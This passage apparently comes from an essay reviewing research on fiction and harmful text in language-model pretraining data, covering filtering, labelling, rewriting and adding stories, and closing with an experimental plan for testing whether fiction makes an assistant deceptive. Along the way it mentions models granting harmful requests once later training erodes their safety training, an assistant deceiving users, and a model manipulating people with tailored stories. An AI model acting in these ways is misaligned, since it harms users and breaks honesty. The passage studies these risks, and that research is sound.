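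Some of that small loss may have nothing to do with fiction. The copies trained for the same number of steps, but the fiction collection had 5.3 billion words and the nonfiction collection 12.4 billion. If each step covered the same amount of text, training went through the fiction more than twice as many times as the nonfiction. Only one model was trained on each collection, so it is also hard to tell how much the scores vary by chance. The tasks included translation, summarizing and general knowledge, but not following a plot or writing a story. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of these two narrative abilities.

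Books as a whole were more useful in an earlier study. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. Removing books, which made up 7 percent of the data, lowered the average score on 27 sets of questions by 2.7 percent. Only removing the general web crawl, which had about four times as much text, lowered it more. Books also contained the most toxic text, meaning text that a classifier rates as profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit. Removing them lowered the model's score for producing toxic text by 6.2 percent and its score for recognizing such text by 1.3 percent.

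The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Most of the titles in Books3 are nonfiction, so nonfiction could have supplied the whole benefit.

The mixes that Wettig and colleagues tuned for benchmarks contained very little creative writing. Adjusting the mix of formats to suit two common tests raised the average score on nine tests by 1.8 points, but the gain came from the whole new mix, so it doesn't show that stories had lowered the model's scores.

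A developer who reduces fiction's weight must also choose what replaces it. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) found that sources differ in which parts of narrative they supply. Reddit has a lot about people's inner lives but little about setting and events, while Wikipedia is the reverse. If a developer replaced novels with Reddit posts, the training data might therefore still describe the temptation to steal but leave out what happens to the thief. The paper suggests controlled experiments with different data mixes, which could show what each kind of narrative contributes.

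### What happens when models never see harmful text

Advocates of removal expect a model to do less of what it hasn't read about, which is roughly true of base models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Up to a 20 percent share, more 4chan text made the base models' output more toxic, but it also made the models better at recognizing toxicity and easier to correct.

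The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of the two sets of prompts. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it generates text.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
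| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10 percent and then shrank. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan posts, so the 2.6 result is less favorable than it looks.

Li and colleagues explain the result through the way networks store concepts. A network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

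entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here v is a direction of length 1, so the value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve concepts, rarely seen concepts were badly entangled but became less so as the network saw more examples. A model that has read little abuse may therefore have no direction for it that is separate from other concepts, in which case a developer who steers the model away from toxicity will also disturb unrelated concepts.

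In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested four of the six options, adding one at a time, using harmful web text rather than fiction. They gave 1.7-billion-parameter models safety training, then briefly trained them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless further training can undo safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

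| Pretraining text | Harmful requests granted |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The above, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The above, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above, plus warning markers in risky text | about 8% |

A model trained on only the safest text was slightly less safe than one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues reason that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point gap could be partly chance, but there is no sign that removing unsafe text helped.

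*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports better results from removing toxic text. The experiment used small models and a corpus of 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. Removing every toxic or hateful sentence, about 3.4 percent of the corpus, clearly reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences and slightly lowered their scores on language tests. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered the language scores equally but reduced bias less. This indicates that the lower scores came from having less text, while the larger drop in bias came from removing toxic sentences in particular.

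These results are compatible. Trhlik and colleagues tested a model right after pretraining, and Li and colleagues also found that clean text produces a cleaner base model. The advantage of training on abusive text appeared only when someone tried to correct the model, as companies do before releasing an assistant.

Filtering works durably for some purposes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked knowledge of the subject even when people tampered with them. The researchers speculate that filtering can suppress precise knowledge but not propensities, such as toxicity, that don't depend on it. If they are right, removing novels about liars would be a poor way to make an assistant honest, because lying to a user doesn't require such knowledge.

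None of this applies straightforwardly to fiction. People on 4chan are abusive in their own voices, whereas a novelist can have a character say abusive things and show what they do to the victim. A toxicity filter would also miss most deception, because people who are deceiving someone usually speak politely.

### Labels, rewritten passages and added stories

During pretraining, Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random into risky text, at about one in twenty positions. This produced the largest single drop in harmful requests granted in the *Safety Pretraining* table. When they introduced the marker only after pretraining, the model still granted about 30 percent of harmful requests.

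That success is surprising, because warnings beside insecure code and disclaimers beside plausible false facts had little effect in the experiments described earlier. One possible reason is that Maini and colleagues used the marker to guide the model's output. As the model writes, a search procedure can compare possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker. A developer could try the same with a fiction marker to steer an assistant away from text that reads like a novel, unless a user asks for a story.

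Li and colleagues got mixed results from labelling training text as toxic or non-toxic. When prompted for non-toxic text, a model trained on the labelled text scored 19 on one set of prompts and 30 on the other, compared with 41 and 31 for the model trained on clean text without labels.

Labelling books as fiction or nonfiction is at least easy. The Norwegian team built a classifier that did it with 98 percent accuracy. Stories on web pages would be harder to label because they are often short and surrounded by other text.

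Rewriting is more expensive and may change more than the developer intends. One page that Maini and colleagues rewrote with a language model describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The new version is a conversation in which a parent gently explains racism to a child. It adds trees to the scene, and its opening leaves out the souvenirs, the detail that reveals most about public attitudes at the time.

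Trhlik and colleagues also had a language model rewrite toxic sentences, but this reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the model introduced its own biases. Narrower rewriting worked better. Randomly swapping references to gender and race reduced bias and slightly improved the language scores.

Rewriting would probably harm fiction more than web pages, because so much of fiction's meaning is in the wording. If *Lolita* were rewritten so that Humbert admitted his guilt on every page, a model could easily learn that he did wrong, but it couldn't learn how to see through a self-serving narrator. That skill is useful for an assistant that reads people's accounts of their own conduct.

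The evidence so far is strongest for adding text, though mainly text about AI. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced bad choices far more than removing discussion of AI did, and doing both brought the rate down to 4 percent. The additions lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four points. Researchers know much less about the effect of adding stories about honest people. *Alignment midtraining for animals* also raises the worry that later training will erase values learned this way.

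### Arguments for curation

The simplest argument for curation is that nobody chose the existing mix of stories to teach norms to a language model. Novelists select events that will hold a reader's attention, publishers select books that will sell, and people post whatever stories they like. A developer who doesn't curate the stories relies on these choices, and there is no reason to expect the resulting mix to suit a model that will answer medical questions and handle strangers' email.

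A second argument for curation is that post-training can be superficial. Right after safety training, the models that Maini and colleagues trained granted almost no harmful requests, whatever text they had trained on before. After a little more training on mathematics, the models differed in how often they granted such requests. If good conduct needs support from pretraining, it makes sense to care what the stories in the pretraining data contain.

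Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, argues for adding stories to training data, which Finn compares to a diet for the imagination. Parents tell children stories about brave and generous people so that they start with a hopeful picture of the world, whereas models have been trained on thousands of stories about murderous machines. Finn says that removing the worst text isn't enough, because models also need examples of someone applying good values to a particular situation.

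The experiment in which children heard about George Washington's honesty gives this some support. But Finn treats it as established that Claude misbehaved because it had read about evil AIs, and Anthropic's experiments did not show this. Finn also acknowledges that no set of stories can cover every dilemma, and doesn't expect a conscience to be easier to instil in machines than in people.

### Objections and replies

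Elkins gives the fullest account of what a model might lose without fiction. Novels follow a feeling through to an act and then to its social consequences. Their characters misjudge one another, revise their opinions, know different parts of the truth, and often don't say what they think. Anyone trying to spot a fraud needs to understand all of this. Elkins accepts that diplomatic letters, scientific papers and ethnographies contain some of the same patterns, but proposes that fiction concentrates them. No experiment has tested this directly.

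Advocates of curation can reply that a model may need some stories about deception, but fewer than it gets. In the 4chan experiment, training data with 10 percent 4chan text worked better with steering than data with none or 20 percent. The best share for fiction is unknown, and may be higher than the share in current web text. An assistant that understands how a con artist wins trust is better placed to warn users, but also to cheat them. Elkins warns that a model that mastered fiction's emotional techniques could manipulate people with stories tailored to each of them.

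Another objection is that filtering could remove books that describe wrongdoing in order to condemn it. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* contains slavery, rape and a mother who kills her child. A filter that counted atrocities would remove it but keep a romance that portrays plantation life as happy. Longpre and colleagues note that the toxicity classifier they used wrongly flags some neutral text and reflects the values of the people who labelled its training examples. If novels were removed wholesale, famous ones would survive in quotations and study guides, while less famous ones, including many by minority writers, would leave little trace, and GPT-4's recall was already worst for novels by Black authors.

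Better filters could solve part of this problem. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts web pages into safe, toxic and "topical", a category for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it. Its F1 score for toxic pages was 0.85, where 1 would mean that it missed none and flagged none wrongly. A novel is harder to classify because a crime and its condemnation may be many pages apart. A developer who values moral criticism could also increase the weight of novels like *Beloved* in the training data.

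The political objection is that a few companies would decide which stories shape a technology that people everywhere use. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a method that scores documents by how close they are to a set of target values, keeps the closest ones, and trains less on documents that reinforce unwanted values. If a company applied this method to novels, it would favour books that agree with its values and penalize those that challenge them. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use techniques like theirs to instil their own values, and they leave open which values a model should have. Even a benign choice can be contentious. *Alignment midtraining for animals* adds documents that promote compassion for animals, and although many people would welcome this, some livestock farmers might not.

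However, companies already make such choices, often by accident, because ordinary quality filters change how much fiction a corpus contains. The realistic alternative to deliberate curation is therefore careless curation, which is no more democratic. Being open about these choices would help more than trying to avoid them. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a report card showing how much of it is unsafe and which harmful topics it contains. A similar card for fiction could list its share of the dataset, its genres, languages and periods, and the rules for excluding books. Outsiders could then criticize the selection, although they still wouldn't have a vote on it.

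Finally, changing a model's behavior in post-training may be cheaper than curating its pretraining data. *Do LLMs Have Values?* recommends further pretraining on a curated corpus only after every cheaper remedy has failed. In a Norwegian experiment, instruction tuning seemed to narrow the gap between models trained with and without copyrighted text. Other experiments show that a small amount of later training can override what a model learned from documents. The fragile refusals in *Safety Pretraining* are a reason not to rely on post-training alone, but they don't require a developer to rework the whole corpus, since adding documents only near the end of pretraining also worked for Tice and colleagues.

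### A developer worried about deception

Suppose a developer has a corpus that is 10 percent fiction and fears that the fiction will make its assistant deceptive. The developer should first test whether the assistant deceives anyone. It could have the assistant discover its own mistake in a customer's accounts, or recommend a product that earns the company a commission, and repeat the tests after some harmless further training. If the assistant stays honest throughout, the developer has little reason to change the fiction in the corpus.

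If it does deceive, the developer should find out how much of the deception in the corpus comes from fiction. Suppose people deceive each other in 20 percent of thousand-word passages of fiction and in 4 percent of other passages. These numbers are invented, but they give:

fiction: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020
other text: 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036

Fiction then accounts for 0.020 / 0.056, or 36 percent, of the passages with deception. Removing all fiction would lower the overall rate of deception from 5.6 to 4 percent, and halving its weight would lower the rate to about 4.8 percent. The developer should also record who deceives and what happens as a result, because a dishonest adviser's role is closer to an assistant's than a poisoner's is.

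These counts can't show what a model learns, so the developer next has to train some small models on equal amounts of text. One would get the original corpus. Others would get a corpus with the fiction at half weight, labelled, or replaced by memoirs and reported news. Another would get the original corpus plus stories about people and AIs who admit their mistakes at work. As a control, the developer would replace ordinary web text with the same memoirs and news, leaving the fiction in. After identical post-training, the developer would test every model's honesty, how well it recognizes other people's lies, and its general ability.

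| Result | Option it favours |
|---|---|
| Replacing the fiction makes no difference to deception, and neither do the added stories | Leave fiction alone and work on post-training |
| Replacing the fiction greatly reduces deception, and the model still recognizes lies | Remove it |
| Half weight achieves most of the reduction, and the model recognizes lies worse only when all the fiction is gone | Reduce its weight |
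| The model with labelled fiction deceives less and keeps its abilities | Label it |
| Dropping only the passages that reward deception works as well as dropping all the fiction | Rewrite those passages |
| Deception persists without fiction but falls with the added stories | Add stories |

Small differences would be hard to detect. The developer would need about 6,700 test conversations per model to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a deception rate of 5 percent from one of 4 percent, and more if results vary between training runs. Small models may also learn less from stories than large ones, so the developer would need to repeat a promising result on a larger model before changing the main corpus.

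A developer who can run only one comparison should probably start by adding stories about honest conduct near the end of pretraining. This doesn't require removing any novels from the training data, and if it fails, the developer can return to the model saved just before adding the stories.
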